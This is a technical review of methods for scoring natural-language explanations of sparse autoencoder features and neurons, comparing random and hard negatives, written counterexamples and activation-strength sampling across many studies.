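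For each feature, the test has up to 50 activating examples, spread over four strength levels, and 50 random inactive ones. It also has up to 50 hard negatives, which are inactive examples on which "a feature with a similar decoder fires". Each example is a target token with up to 32 tokens before it. If "inactive" refers only to the target token, the feature may still activate earlier in the excerpt, so excluding active examples may not remove all the overlap between the two features.

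Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B alternated as explainer and scorer. Delisle and Tan computed the AUROC using the strength of the scorer's preference for "Yes" over "No" as its confidence. The table gives the averages for the randomly chosen features of the standard SAEs.

| Model under study | Qwen explains: random negatives | Qwen explains: hard negatives | Mistral explains: random negatives | Mistral explains: hard negatives |
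|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.638 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.764 | 0.673 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |
| Average | 0.792 | 0.677 | 0.757 | 0.679 |

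Hard negatives lower the AUROC by an average of 0.115 with Qwen as explainer and 0.078 with Mistral, or 39% and 30% of its distance from chance. Across both kinds of SAE, both sets of features and both role assignments, the AUROC is lower with hard negatives in 63 of 64 comparisons. The exception is the set of most important features in the standard SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B, with Mistral as explainer.

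Hard negatives also remove most of the differences between models. Against random negatives, the features of Gemma-2-9B look easier to explain than those of GPT-2 (0.833 against 0.753 with Qwen explaining). Against hard negatives, the two score about the same. This doesn't show that the explanations are equally good, because the Gemma-2-9B SAE has 14,336 features and the GPT-2 SAE has 3,072, so Gemma's features may have closer neighbours. The two smallest SAEs, for GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, show the smallest drops in both role assignments, which fits this explanation, but they also have the lowest scores against random negatives.

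One of the paper's findings depends on the choice of negatives. Using random negatives, Delisle and Tan report that in five of the eight models, the most important features are easier to explain in the bypass SAE than in the standard one, whichever model writes the explanations. With hard negatives, all five gains remain when Qwen writes the explanations, at 0.08 to 0.22. When Mistral writes them, only Pythia-1.4B keeps its full gain, and the gains for GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B disappear. The paper gives uncertainty intervals only for the comparison on random negatives, so some of these smaller differences could be noise.

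### Why the drop was smaller than in 2024

EleutherAI's explanations lost nearly all of their advantage over chance, and those of Delisle and Tan lost roughly a third. The tests differ in at least four ways that could explain this:

| | EleutherAI, 2024 | Delisle and Tan, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts that activate both features | Left in | Excluded, at least at the target token |
| Texts from the neighbours | The ten strongest per neighbour | Examples on which a neighbour activates |
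| Size of the SAEs | About 131,000 features in the GPT-2 SAEs of the main experiments | 3,072 to 16,384 features |
| Measure | Balanced accuracy of yes-or-no answers | AUROC of graded answers |

The change of measure may matter as much as the filter. Suppose a scorer gives every positive a 90% probability of activating the feature and every hard negative a 70% probability. It answers "yes" to all of them, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, but its AUROC is 1 because every positive ranks above every negative. EleutherAI's scorer may have been partly able to tell neighbouring features apart even if this didn't show in its yes-or-no answers. Measuring how much of the 2024 drop came from co-firing would require running the same test with and without the shared contexts.

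Even the milder result, an AUROC of 0.68, reflects poorly on the explanations, because it means that the scorer ranks a neighbour's text above the feature's own text about one time in three.

### The case for random negatives

Random negatives are easy to obtain and need no decisions about similarity, but they save little money. By the 2024 estimates of Paulo and colleagues, scoring another 100 contexts with Llama 70B would cost less than a cent per feature. *Descriptive Collision* estimates that its discrimination score costs roughly 32 times as much as a detection score, but it seems to count a detection score as a single call to the judge. With eight neighbours and four pairs each, its method uses 64 texts per feature, fewer than the 200 contexts of Paulo and colleagues, although judging texts one at a time costs more than judging them in batches.

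A better argument for random negatives is that they estimate specificity on ordinary text. A score on hard negatives has no such fixed meaning, because it changes with the distance of the neighbouring features, as EleutherAI found, and with how they are chosen. *Descriptive Collision* expects different similarity measures to give different scores, and only conjectures that they would rank explanations in much the same order.

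Hard-negative scores are risky for comparing whole SAEs because an SAE with many near-duplicate features will score badly however good the explainer is. Goodfire reports that its SAE often contains such "echo" features, which seem to activate on similar inputs, and no short description could reliably tell two of them apart.

The objection is much weaker when a researcher compares two explanations of the same feature, because both are tested on the same texts from the same neighbours. Even so, decoder neighbours have not become a standard option. The only hard negatives described in EleutherAI's documentation for Delphi, *Automated Interpretability*, come from a search by text similarity.

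## Tests with similar or purpose-written texts

Testers can also get hard negatives by searching the corpus for texts that resemble the activating ones, or by asking a language model to write new texts. The texts found by searching serve as negatives in an ordinary detection test. Written texts allow a reversed test, in which the tester starts with texts that fit the explanation and runs the model under study to see whether the feature activates on them.

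### Searching the corpus

Delphi's search option uses FAISS, a software library that finds a vector's nearest neighbours in a large collection. As *Automated Interpretability* describes it, an embedding model first turns the activating and non-activating contexts into vectors. FAISS then builds an index and returns the non-activating contexts closest in meaning to the activating ones. The search returns only non-activating contexts, so it avoids the mislabelled negatives of EleutherAI's neighbour test.

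Given the frequencies assumed for the invented "stop" feature, a cache of 10 million tokens would contain about 1,250 contexts that include "stop" but don't activate the feature. If searching for these contexts raised their share of the negative examples from 0.4% to 20%, the expected balanced accuracy of the explanation "the word stop" would fall from 99.8% to 90%.

Whether an embedding search finds good counterexamples depends on how the embedding model measures similarity. Delphi's example settings use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small general-purpose model that gives each text a single vector. That vector mostly reflects the topic of the whole context, while the feature may respond to one word in it. The contexts nearest to "don't stop the music" could be about concerts and not contain "stop", and a scorer with the explanation "the word stop" would reject them as easily as random ones. Embedding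 search should therefore work better for features that respond to a topic than for features that respond to a word or a punctuation mark. For word and punctuation features, decoder neighbours or a plain text search may find better counterexamples.

The tester also decides how large a pool to search and how far down the ranking to go. A larger pool contains closer matches, but the closest may be near-copies of activating texts, too similar to tell apart using any short explanation.

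Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, also choose negative sentences by similarity, so that the test has a better chance of proving an explanation wrong. They argue that existing explanations are too broad and ignore that a feature may respond to several unrelated things. They report that the similar negatives expose biases in existing interpretability methods. They also propose a structured format that splits an explanation into components, and an explainer that refines its explanations step by step in a tree search, both of which improved the quality of the explanations. Splitting makes sense for a feature with two unrelated triggers because a single phrase that covers both is likely to cover much else.

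### Showing hard negatives to the explainer

Delphi's default explainer is given only activating examples, so it has to guess which texts don't activate the feature. The contrastive explainer is also given non-activating examples. In the example settings, its prompt includes up to 15 activating examples and up to 5 non-activating ones. If "don't stop" is among the activating examples and "bus stop" is among the others, the prompt contains evidence that "the word stop" is too broad an explanation.

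Delphi automatically switches to the contrastive explainer when the user selects FAISS negatives, so the setting changes both the explanation and the test. Harder negatives lower the score and better explanations raise it, so the net change doesn't show the size of either effect. To separate them, a researcher would have to score both the old and new explanations on both kinds of negatives.

Scoring could also be circular if the explainer and the scorer are given the same retrieved negatives, because the explainer can then list them as exceptions. The documentation describes a split of the contexts into training and test sets, but not whether the split includes the retrieved negatives.

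Separate texts would not fully solve this, because the same search tends to return the same kind of text. Suppose that 100 of the 400 non-activating contexts with "stop" concern bus stops, and that the search returns only these. The contrastive explainer writes "the word stop, except in bus stops". On fresh negatives from the same search, this explanation has a balanced accuracy of 100%, compared with 50% for "the word stop". On ordinary text, its precision is 25%, compared with 20% for "the word stop". The exception is correct, but the explanation is still far too broad, and the test contains no texts that could show that. Grading with negatives from another source, such as decoder neighbours or written texts, would be fairer.

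### Writing texts that fit the explanation

A written test needs no scorer. A language model writes texts that fit the explanation, and the tester runs the model under study on them. The result is the share of texts that activate the feature, which directly estimates the explanation's precision. If "stop" appeared in the written texts in the same ways as in ordinary text, the explanation "the word stop" would get 20%. The explanation "stop after don't" would get 100% even though it is narrow, so a written test can complement detection but cannot replace it.

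In purpose-written texts, how often each kind of example appears depends on the writer's habits rather than on its frequency in a corpus. A model that often writes "Don't stop now!" would make the broad explanation look better than it is. The result also depends on how literally the writer takes the explanation, how varied the texts are, and how strong an activation has to be to count.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind on the explanations that Bills and colleagues had published for 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL. They read each explanation literally, as a claim that the neuron activates on every text that mentions the concept and on no others. They tested a random sample of 300 from the roughly 1,700 explanations that already looked very good, with simulation scores of at least 0.8.

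To find texts that the explanation wrongly covers, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence containing each. To find texts that it misses, they searched a large corpus for token sequences that activate the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether these sequences fit the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and excluded ambiguous ones.

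Average precision was 0.64, average recall was 0.50, and mean F1 was 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons got an F1 of zero. One neuron explained as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia that mentions no day. Across the 300 neurons, the correlation between F1 and simulation score was −0.1, but all 300 had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a range this narrow weakens any correlation.

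Huang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the simulation test, whose five top-activating and five random texts seldom include a counterexample. A list of phrases that fit the explanation is much more likely to include one. If a neuron activates only on "2000" but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001", about half of the phrases should contain "2001".

The precision of 0.64 does not apply to ordinary text, since a list of examples gives rare phrases as much weight as common ones. Precision also depends on how the writer interprets vague wording. More than 30% of the explanations by Bills and colleagues contain the phrase "related to". Another explanation, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", doesn't make clear whether a question mark counts, so a strict writer and a lenient one would get different precisions for it.

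### Published explanations that produce no activation

Later studies applied the same idea to SAE features and found larger failures. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) present an agent that writes texts to test its own explanations, including some that test the limits of a pattern. For one feature of Qwen3-4B, Neuronpedia's method produced the explanation "English negative contractions using 'n't'", but the feature responded to "can't" and had zero activation on texts with "won't" and "don't". The sentence "He turned the lock on the door" did not activate a Gemma 2 2B feature that responds to locks in multithreaded code, so an explanation that mentioned only the word "lock" would have been too broad.

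Han and colleagues also compared two scores for the Neuronpedia-style explanations, all written by GPT-5, on ten features in each of four layers of three models. Predictive accuracy, which measures how well an explanation predicts activations on held-out text, ranged from 0.52 to 0.70 across the 12 layers and averaged 0.64. Generative accuracy, which measures how reliably texts written from the explanation activate the feature, ranged from 0.09 to 0.75 and averaged 0.30. The two scores are not directly comparable because they have different baselines. But in layer 23 of Qwen3-4B, generative accuracy was only 0.09 while predictive accuracy was a typical 0.65, so predictive accuracy did not indicate the failure. The figures for individual layers are rough because each covers only ten features.

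He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, give two cases in which a text written from an explanation on Neuronpedia did not activate the feature at all:

| Feature | Highest activation in Neuronpedia's cache | Explanation, in short | Activation on a text written from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 80.6 | Neuronpedia: coding syntax and web development | 0 |
| | | SAEExplainer: the Dart programming language and its libraries | 135.5 |
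| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 3.0 | Neuronpedia, with GPT-5: third-person singular verbs ending in "-s" | 0 |
| | | SAEExplainer: film titles that include the word "Hates" | 12.4 |

Both failed explanations look too broad rather than unrelated to the feature, although He and colleagues describe the one about verbs as a hallucination. The word "hates" is a third-person singular verb ending in "-s", and Dart is a programming language. The text written from the verb explanation contains "checks", "signs" and "sends", none of which activates the feature.

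Across two layers in each of three models, Neuronpedia's default explanations had a generative accuracy of 16% to 38%, compared with 19% to 56% for Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations and 27% to 58% for SAEExplainer's. A stronger general-purpose explainer can therefore provide most of the gain over the default without special training.

SAEExplainer's scores also need some caution, because He and colleagues trained it on much the same test. For each feature, it proposed several explanations, another model wrote texts from each, and the training favoured the explanation whose texts produced the highest activation. This can make explanations more precise. For one feature, "HTML tags and their attributes" got a generative accuracy of 0, and a later explanation that named the superscript tags got 1. However, the training also rewards describing only the feature's strongest trigger. Leaving out weaker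 triggers doesn't lower an explanation's score, because the test texts are written from the explanation and so don't cover what it omits.

### When the feature is at fault

A text written to match a reasonable explanation can still fail to activate the feature. The feature may activate on some texts of a kind but not on others that look the same. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature, say for mathematics, stays inactive on algebra because a more specific algebra feature activates instead. Texts about algebra then count against the explanation "mathematics", although the problem is how the SAE divided up the concept.

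Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this without using the explanation. They collected 15 activating examples for each feature, with ten tokens of text on either side of the activating token, and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts that kept whatever the examples had in common. They call the share of new texts that activate the feature its "sensitivity". "Activation rate" is a clearer name here, because the share is a property of the feature, not of a scorer.

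For Gemma 2 2B, the average activation rate was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in SAEs with a million. In one of the larger SAEs, 1,347 of the features tested had explanations that scored at least 0.9 on SAEBench's detection test. Of these, 82 (6%) had an activation rate of 0.5 or less, and 23 had a rate of 0.2 or less. An explanation can therefore score high on detection even when its feature misses most texts of the kind it seems to represent, because detection takes its positives only from texts on which the feature activates.

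Patchy features are too few to explain the low generative accuracies, though. The rates are much higher when the writer works from examples instead of an explanation:

| Study | What the writer worked from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Explanations of neurons with high simulation scores | Precision of 0.64 |
| Han and colleagues | Neuronpedia-style explanations by GPT-5 | Generative accuracy of 0.09 to 0.75, depending on the layer |
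| He and colleagues | Neuronpedia's default explanations | Generative accuracy of 0.16 to 0.38, depending on the layer |
| Tian and colleagues | Activating examples, without an explanation | Average activation rate of 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the SAE |

The table probably overstates the difference. The studies used different models and features. Tian and colleagues also kept only features that activated at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and still activated on at least 90% of their own examples after the examples were shortened. These filters removed 51% of the features in the smaller SAEs and 79% in the largest. Many of the excluded features may depend on longer stretches of text, which would make them hard to activate with any short written passage.

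In preliminary experiments with the same set-up, Tian and colleagues added automatically generated descriptions to the writer's prompt, and the new texts became less likely to activate the feature. After reading samples, they attributed this to the descriptions being too general and imprecise.

A tester can run both versions of the test on a single feature. If texts written from examples activate it 90% of the time and texts written from the explanation only 20% of the time, the explanation is probably the problem. If both rates are low, a better explanation may not exist. Someone comparing explainers shouldn't penalise them for features that activate inconsistently on similar texts, but someone who wants to rely on a label such as "harmful requests" needs to know about every failure, whatever its cause.

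### Written counterexamples to "reasoning features"

Several research groups have looked for features that represent reasoning by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on other text. This comparison has the same weakness as random negatives. Ordinary web text seldom contains phrases like "Wait" or "Let's break down", so a feature that responds only to these phrases also separates the two groups of text. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (which appeared at ICML as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*), Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested such features with two kinds of constructed text.

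For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, the study tested the 100 features with the largest difference in activation. It inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into web text, for example three tokens at the start or scattered throughout. Activation rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect, in 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For the three main models, 23% to 66% of features showed large effects of at least 0.8 standard deviations. There is therefore good evidence that many features react to certain words, but the stronger claim that a few words drive a feature is well supported for fewer of them.

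Ma, Liang and colleagues then examined 248 features that had not reacted to the inserted tokens. Gemini 3 Pro read examples of each feature's activations, proposed what it responds to, and wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- Texts without reasoning that contain the proposed pattern. These counted if the activation exceeded half of the highest value on the original reasoning texts.
- Paraphrases of reasoning texts that keep the reasoning but avoid the pattern. These counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that value.

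The process ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early after three successes of each kind. One example of the first kind is a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that begins "Okay, the biggest issue". None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

This is good evidence against the claim that any of these features activates only on reasoning. It doesn't provide an error rate, because the search continues until it finds counterexamples, however rare such texts are in practice. It would also help to know how many features with a correct, simple explanation would pass the same test, since a capable model with ten attempts can probably find an exception to almost any short description. Ma, Liang and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features and leave open the possibility that reasoning is spread over many of them.

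### Are written texts a fair test?

The usual objection to all these tests is that purpose-written texts are unlike anything in the corpus. It applies most strongly to the injected tokens, which can produce sentences nobody would write. It also applies to the high activations in *SAEExplainer*. The text about film titles has three titles with "Hates" in one sentence, and its activation is four times the highest value in Neuronpedia's cache. This result confirms the trigger but does not show how well the explanation fits ordinary text.

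Fluent texts are more reliable as tests. Tian and colleagues had human annotators compare 102 texts with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where each text came from. The annotators rated 79% of the 62 written texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. They rated only one of the 62 as unrelated. The features may have responded to something the annotators could not see, but a short explanation probably could not have described it either.

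The test still has some artefacts. In about 30% of the written texts, five or fewer tokens came before the word that should have activated the feature, and these texts failed more often. Eight features had a detection score above 0.9 but an activation rate of zero, and Tian and colleagues suspect that three of them failed because the texts began too abruptly. Asking the writer for a longer lead-in should fix this.

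If a detection test combines written negatives with positives from the corpus, style alone could also reveal which are which. Corpus contexts often begin and end mid-sentence, while written texts tend to be complete and tidy. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports a comparable leak in stored fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia. In runs on GPT-2 features, the negatives had an average of 3.6 marked tokens, against 1.9 for the positives. A rule given the number of marks on the negatives, but not the explanation, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that scored the runs.

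The models did not seem to use this clue, so a leak does not necessarily inflate a score. But an explainer or scorer trained on such data could learn to exploit it. Chen recommends reporting each score next to the best result of any rule that ignores the explanation. For written negatives, such a rule could simply check whether the text begins with a capital letter. A tester can also remove most of the difference in style by having one model write both the texts that fit the explanation and those that nearly fit it. The tester then runs the feature on all of them to get the labels.

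## Tests that vary how strongly the positives activate the feature

Testers can use harder negatives to check whether an explanation is too broad, but they need positives, especially ones that activate the feature only weakly, to check whether it is too narrow. Early researchers studying neurons paid little attention to weak activations. They read the texts that activated a neuron most strongly, wrote down what those texts had in common, and often checked that explanation on other strongly activating texts.

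### Explanations from the strongest activations

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that the sentences that activate a neuron most in one dataset can suggest a clear explanation that other datasets contradict. They ran sentences from four datasets through BERT, an early language model from Google, and read the ten from each dataset that activated each neuron most. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date, and those from a set of novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

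Other neurons gave similar results. Two annotators, who did not know which sentences were top-activating and which were random, both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and in 14% of the sets of random sentences. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. However, the annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions in BERT's activation space, although there is no particular reason for such directions to represent anything. A clear pattern among the top ten texts is therefore weak evidence that the unit represents that pattern.

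Including weaker activations would not have solved the whole problem, because a test also needs a varied corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues also tracked how often individual words occur as activation rises. In the novels, 27% of word-neuron pairs showed a steady rise or fall, but only 5.9% showed the same trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

### Top-and-random scoring

Bills and colleagues automated the reading of top examples. They ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and gave the explainer the 20 that activated the neuron most, because these led to better explanations than random texts did. This account comes from *Automated Interpretability*, 2024 course notes by David Atkinson and Sheridan Feucht that share a title with the Delphi documentation.

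Choosing texts for the simulation test was harder. Most neurons activate rarely, so a small random sample contains few activations to predict, and many neurons respond to too many different things for a simple explanation to cover. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score, computed on a mix of top-activating and random texts. Scores on this mix were higher, although the average for neurons in layer 10 was only 0.147. A little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. They took this to mean that these explanations account for most of the neurons' "top-activating behavior", which is a narrower claim than explaining all of the neurons' behavior.

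Researchers later applied this procedure to SAEs. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a typical version, which uses one 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text. The explainer sees 5 of the 20 fragments with the strongest activation, and the simulator predicts activations on 5 other strong fragments and 5 random ones. Activation must vary within each random fragment, because a correlation is undefined if the feature is zero throughout. In practice, all ten fragments therefore activate the feature, so the random half adds weaker positives but no negatives.

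Correlation also gives strong activations extra influence, even after the texts have been chosen. Suppose that 5% of the tokens in a test have an activation of 10, another 5% have an activation of 2, and the rest have zero. Suppose also that an explanation covers only the strong tokens, so the simulator predicts 10 for those and zero for the rest. The explanation misses half of the active tokens, yet the correlation is 0.98. If the strong tokens make up only 0.5% of the test and the weak ones still make up 5%, the explanation misses ten out of eleven active tokens and the correlation is still 0.85.

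Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that oversampling the top contexts introduces bias, but explain that it reduces chance variation without scoring more contexts, which is useful when each one is expensive to score. This argument is weaker for detection, which is much cheaper.

### The explainer's examples and the scorer's test

A statement that someone "used top activations" can refer to the examples in the explainer's prompt or to the positives in the scorer's test. The two choices are independent, and together they give four designs:

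| | Test positives: strongest only | Test positives: whole range |
|---|---|---|
| **Explainer sees the strongest only** | Nobody notices what the explanation misses, because the test leaves out the same contexts as the prompt | The score falls if weak contexts differ from strong ones |
| **Explainer sees the whole range** | Covering weak contexts earns nothing, and costs points if it made the explanation vague | The score rewards covering weak contexts that the explainer had a chance to learn about |

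Top-and-random scoring falls between the two columns. Neuronpedia's fuzzing score uses ten levels of activation strength, so it belongs in the right-hand column regardless of which examples the explainer was given.

Each column favours explanations written from the same kind of examples it tests. EleutherAI found that explanations written from the whole range did better on a test of the whole range, and remarked that "matching the train and test distribution should lead to higher scores." By the same reasoning, explanations written from top contexts should do better on tests of top contexts. The right-hand column is more informative only because the whole range covers all the texts in which the feature activates, while the top of the range covers a small and unusual part of them.

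### Equal numbers or equal steps of strength

Two common methods spread positives over the whole range of activation strength. Decile sampling divides the activating contexts, ranked by strength, into ten groups of equal size. The other method divides the strength scale into ten equal steps, from zero to the feature's maximum, and takes the same number of contexts from each step. The two methods give very different samples because most features have many weak activations and few strong ones.

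Suppose that a feature activates in 1,000 contexts, and that its activation strengths are exponentially distributed with a mean of 1 and reach a maximum of about 7.5. If that range is divided into ten equal steps, the lowest step contains about 530 contexts and the highest only one or two. The upper five steps contain about 24 contexts, or 2.4% of the total, but they would make up half of a test that drew equally from each step, if the tester could find enough examples.

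Suppose an explanation covers 90% of the contexts in the upper five steps and 50% of those in the lower five. With equal steps, its measured sensitivity is 70%, but its sensitivity over all activating contexts is 51%. Decile sampling also gives 51% on average.

A single outlier makes equal steps worse. If one context had a strength of 15, every step would double in width and the lowest would contain 78% of the contexts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, by Riteng Zhang and Xiaoqian Wang, makes the same objection to scoring methods that scale activations by the maximum, because clearly different strengths then get the same label. The 0-to-10 scale in the procedure above has this problem even without outliers. If the explainer's numbers are rounded to the nearest integer, every activation below 5% of the maximum becomes zero. In this example, that includes the peak activation of 31% of the activating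 contexts.

Equal steps are still useful for graphing how accuracy changes with activation strength. EleutherAI did this with 1,000 examples of single features in twenty activation intervals. But it is a mistake to average accuracy across the intervals and treat the result as the feature's overall sensitivity.

Decile sampling mainly reduces chance variation compared with a simple random draw. In a sample of 100 positives, it takes exactly 10 from the weakest tenth, while a random draw often takes as few as 7 or as many as 13.

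### The sampling experiments

Paulo and colleagues tested what happens when only the explainer's examples change. They used more than 500 features and scored every explanation with decile sampling and random negatives. The table gives the median scores, with the range of the middle half of features for detection:

| Examples shown to the explainer | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
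| Random draw from all activating contexts | 0.74 (0.62–0.84) | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Spread over the quantiles | 0.74 (0.64–0.85) | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Strongest contexts only | 0.72 (0.62–0.82) | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Explanations written from top contexts score only two points lower on detection than those written from a broader sample, and their embedding scores are slightly higher. Paulo and colleagues write that sampling more broadly "significantly improved the scores", but the gain in the median is small compared with the differences in score between features.

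The gap is small because two larger effects partly cancel out. Explanations from top contexts are more specific, so the scorer rejects more of the negatives. It also misses more of the positives, especially in the weakest tenths. With explanations from the whole range, accuracy also falls on weak positives, but less steeply.

A test on top contexts alone would keep the advantage and hide the cost. Here is an invented example with roughly the right averages:

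| | Specificity | Sensitivity, all tenths | Score, all tenths | Sensitivity, top tenth | Score, top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation from top contexts | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.875 |
| Explanation from the whole range | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The top-context explanation goes from two points behind to more than seven points ahead. The example assumes that this explanation is also slightly better on the top contexts, which is realistic because Paulo and colleagues report that broad sampling sometimes comes at the expense of the strongest examples.

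The experiment used random negatives, which probably helped the broader explanations. With negatives from similar features, the more specific explanations could make up the two-point gap and score higher, so the experiment does not show which examples an explainer should be given.

EleutherAI had run an earlier version with SAEs for GPT-2. It tried several prompts:

- the 10, 20 or 40 strongest examples
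- 20 or 40 examples drawn from the strongest 200
- 10, 20 or 40 examples drawn from all activating contexts
- 20 from the strongest 200 and 20 from all activating contexts

Explanations based on only the top examples again scored worse than those based on the whole range, in both detection and fuzzing. EleutherAI described the top-example explanations as narrow. The matching results make it somewhat more likely that the effect is not specific to Gemma, although largely the same researchers ran both experiments and used nearly the same test.

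The strongest 200 contexts are also a larger share of the total for rare features than for frequent ones. They are the top 1% for a feature with 20,000 activating contexts but the top half for one with 400, where sampling from them is already fairly broad. A percentage cut-off would make comparisons between frequent and rare features easier to interpret.

### The buffer and food features

Two features from the Gemma SAEs show how much the choice of examples can matter for a single feature. Paulo and colleagues picked them as illustrations, so they are more extreme than the medians.

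| Feature | Explainer's examples | Explanation, in short | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer, layer 8 | Strongest contexts | A buffer that separates, shields or protects | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| | Whole range | Buffers, zones or cushions, and also "buff", "buffs" or "Buffy" | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Food, layer 32 | Strongest contexts | Food, eating, serving and leftovers | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| | Whole range | Tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity | 0.54 | 0.57 |

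With 100 positives and 100 negatives, a detection score of 0.74 means 52 mistakes. Random text rarely mentions buffers, so most of these mistakes are probably missed positives. If they all were, the first buffer explanation would have a sensitivity of 0.48. The second explanation results in 14 mistakes, so its sensitivity is at least 0.86.

The weaker activations of this feature therefore follow a pattern that a language model can describe. The feature seems to respond to the letters "buff", and its strongest activations happen to occur in text about buffers. An explainer that is given only those contexts has no evidence that the feature also responds to *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*. The narrow explanation would probably have received a nearly perfect score if it had been tested on the same contexts.

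The broad sample led the explainer to a poor explanation of the food feature. The explanation mentions prepositions and articles, which occur in almost every English sentence, so the scorer cannot use it to separate positives from negatives. Random negatives are therefore enough to show that this explanation is too broad, although they do not show the same problem with "the word stop".

The other food explanation scored 0.89 on a test with positives from all ten strength levels. An average of 0.89 requires a sensitivity of at least 0.78, so the scorer must also have classified most of the weak contexts as food. The feature's pattern was present across the whole range, and the explainer missed it when the examples were less clear.

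In practice, a tester could write both explanations and keep whichever scores higher on the whole range, which would give 0.93 and 0.89 for these two features. The tester would have to score the winner again on new contexts, because choosing the higher of two noisy scores favours an explanation that scored well by chance.

### Telling strong activations from weaker ones

Even with decile sampling, detection only tests whether the feature is active, so a context from the top tenth and one from the bottom tenth both count as 1. But some explanations also make claims about strength. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) lists a feature that GPT-4 explained as the number "5", with "moderate to low activation for personal names and some nouns". Detection could check that the feature activates on both the number and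 the names, but not which of them activates it more.

Zhang and Wang propose a ranking test called DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation). In each question, a language model sees the explanation and three examples, one each with high, medium and low activation, and ranks them by activation without seeing the values. The score is the share of questions with a completely correct order, so random guessing gives one in six, or 17%.

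To compare DAME with other scoring methods, they constructed 80 synthetic features, each with a rule that assigns one kind of text a high activation, another a middle one and a third zero. For every feature they wrote a correct explanation and a reversed one, which swaps high and middle but names the same active texts. Each method then scored both explanations on 18 sets of three texts. The question was how often the correct explanation got the higher score:

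| Method | Correct explanation scored higher | With ties counted as half |
|---|---|---|
| DAME ranking | 80 of 80 | 80 |
| Predicting strength in fixed steps | 67 of 80 | 70.5 |
| Binary detection | at most 22 of 80 | 46.5 |
| Binary scoring in the style of SAEBench | at most 22 of 80 | 24.5 |
| Fuzzing-style scoring | at most 22 of 80 | 19.5 |

The last column follows from the differences that Zhang and Wang report. It implies that binary detection gave both explanations the same score for at least 49 features, as expected, because the two explanations agree about which texts are active. The two lowest results are more surprising. They fall below the 40 or so that a method ignoring strength would get, so these methods favoured the reversed explanation. The fuzzing-style test was adapted for synthetic texts, and its result may not carry over to the original method.

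The experiment shows that binary scores barely reflect the order of activation strengths. It does not show that they are bad at detecting narrow explanations, since both explanations cover every active text. Many explanations include no information about strength, and for those the ranking test depends on whether the strongest contexts are also the most typical.

On real SAEs, the "high", "medium" and "low" groups can be unevenly spaced across a feature's active sequences. The procedure sorts these sequences from strongest to weakest activation and reserves the top 20 for the explainer. The next 20 form the high group, the 20 after that the medium group, and the last 20 the low group. For a feature with 80 active sequences, these four sets cover the whole range. For one with 800, the high and medium groups both come from the top 7.5%, and the test skips the 720 sequences between the medium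 and low groups.

The test also leaves out rare features. A feature needs at least 80 active sequences, and the usual scan covers 1,600 (50 batches of 32). The feature must activate in at least 5% of these sequences, even though each is only 16 tokens long. Most of the features that Paulo and colleagues studied are far rarer than that. A longer scan would fix this but require more computation.

Zhang and Wang also object to binary tests because a uniform random sample may contain no positives for a rare feature. This objection does not apply to the usual detection test, which deliberately selects its positives.

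### Do weak activations deserve equal weight?

The best argument for top-activation sampling is that strong activations have more effect on the model. An activation of 6 changes the rebuilt vector twelve times as much as one of 0.5. If the aim is to explain what the feature contributes, missing a strong context should lower the score more than missing a weak one.

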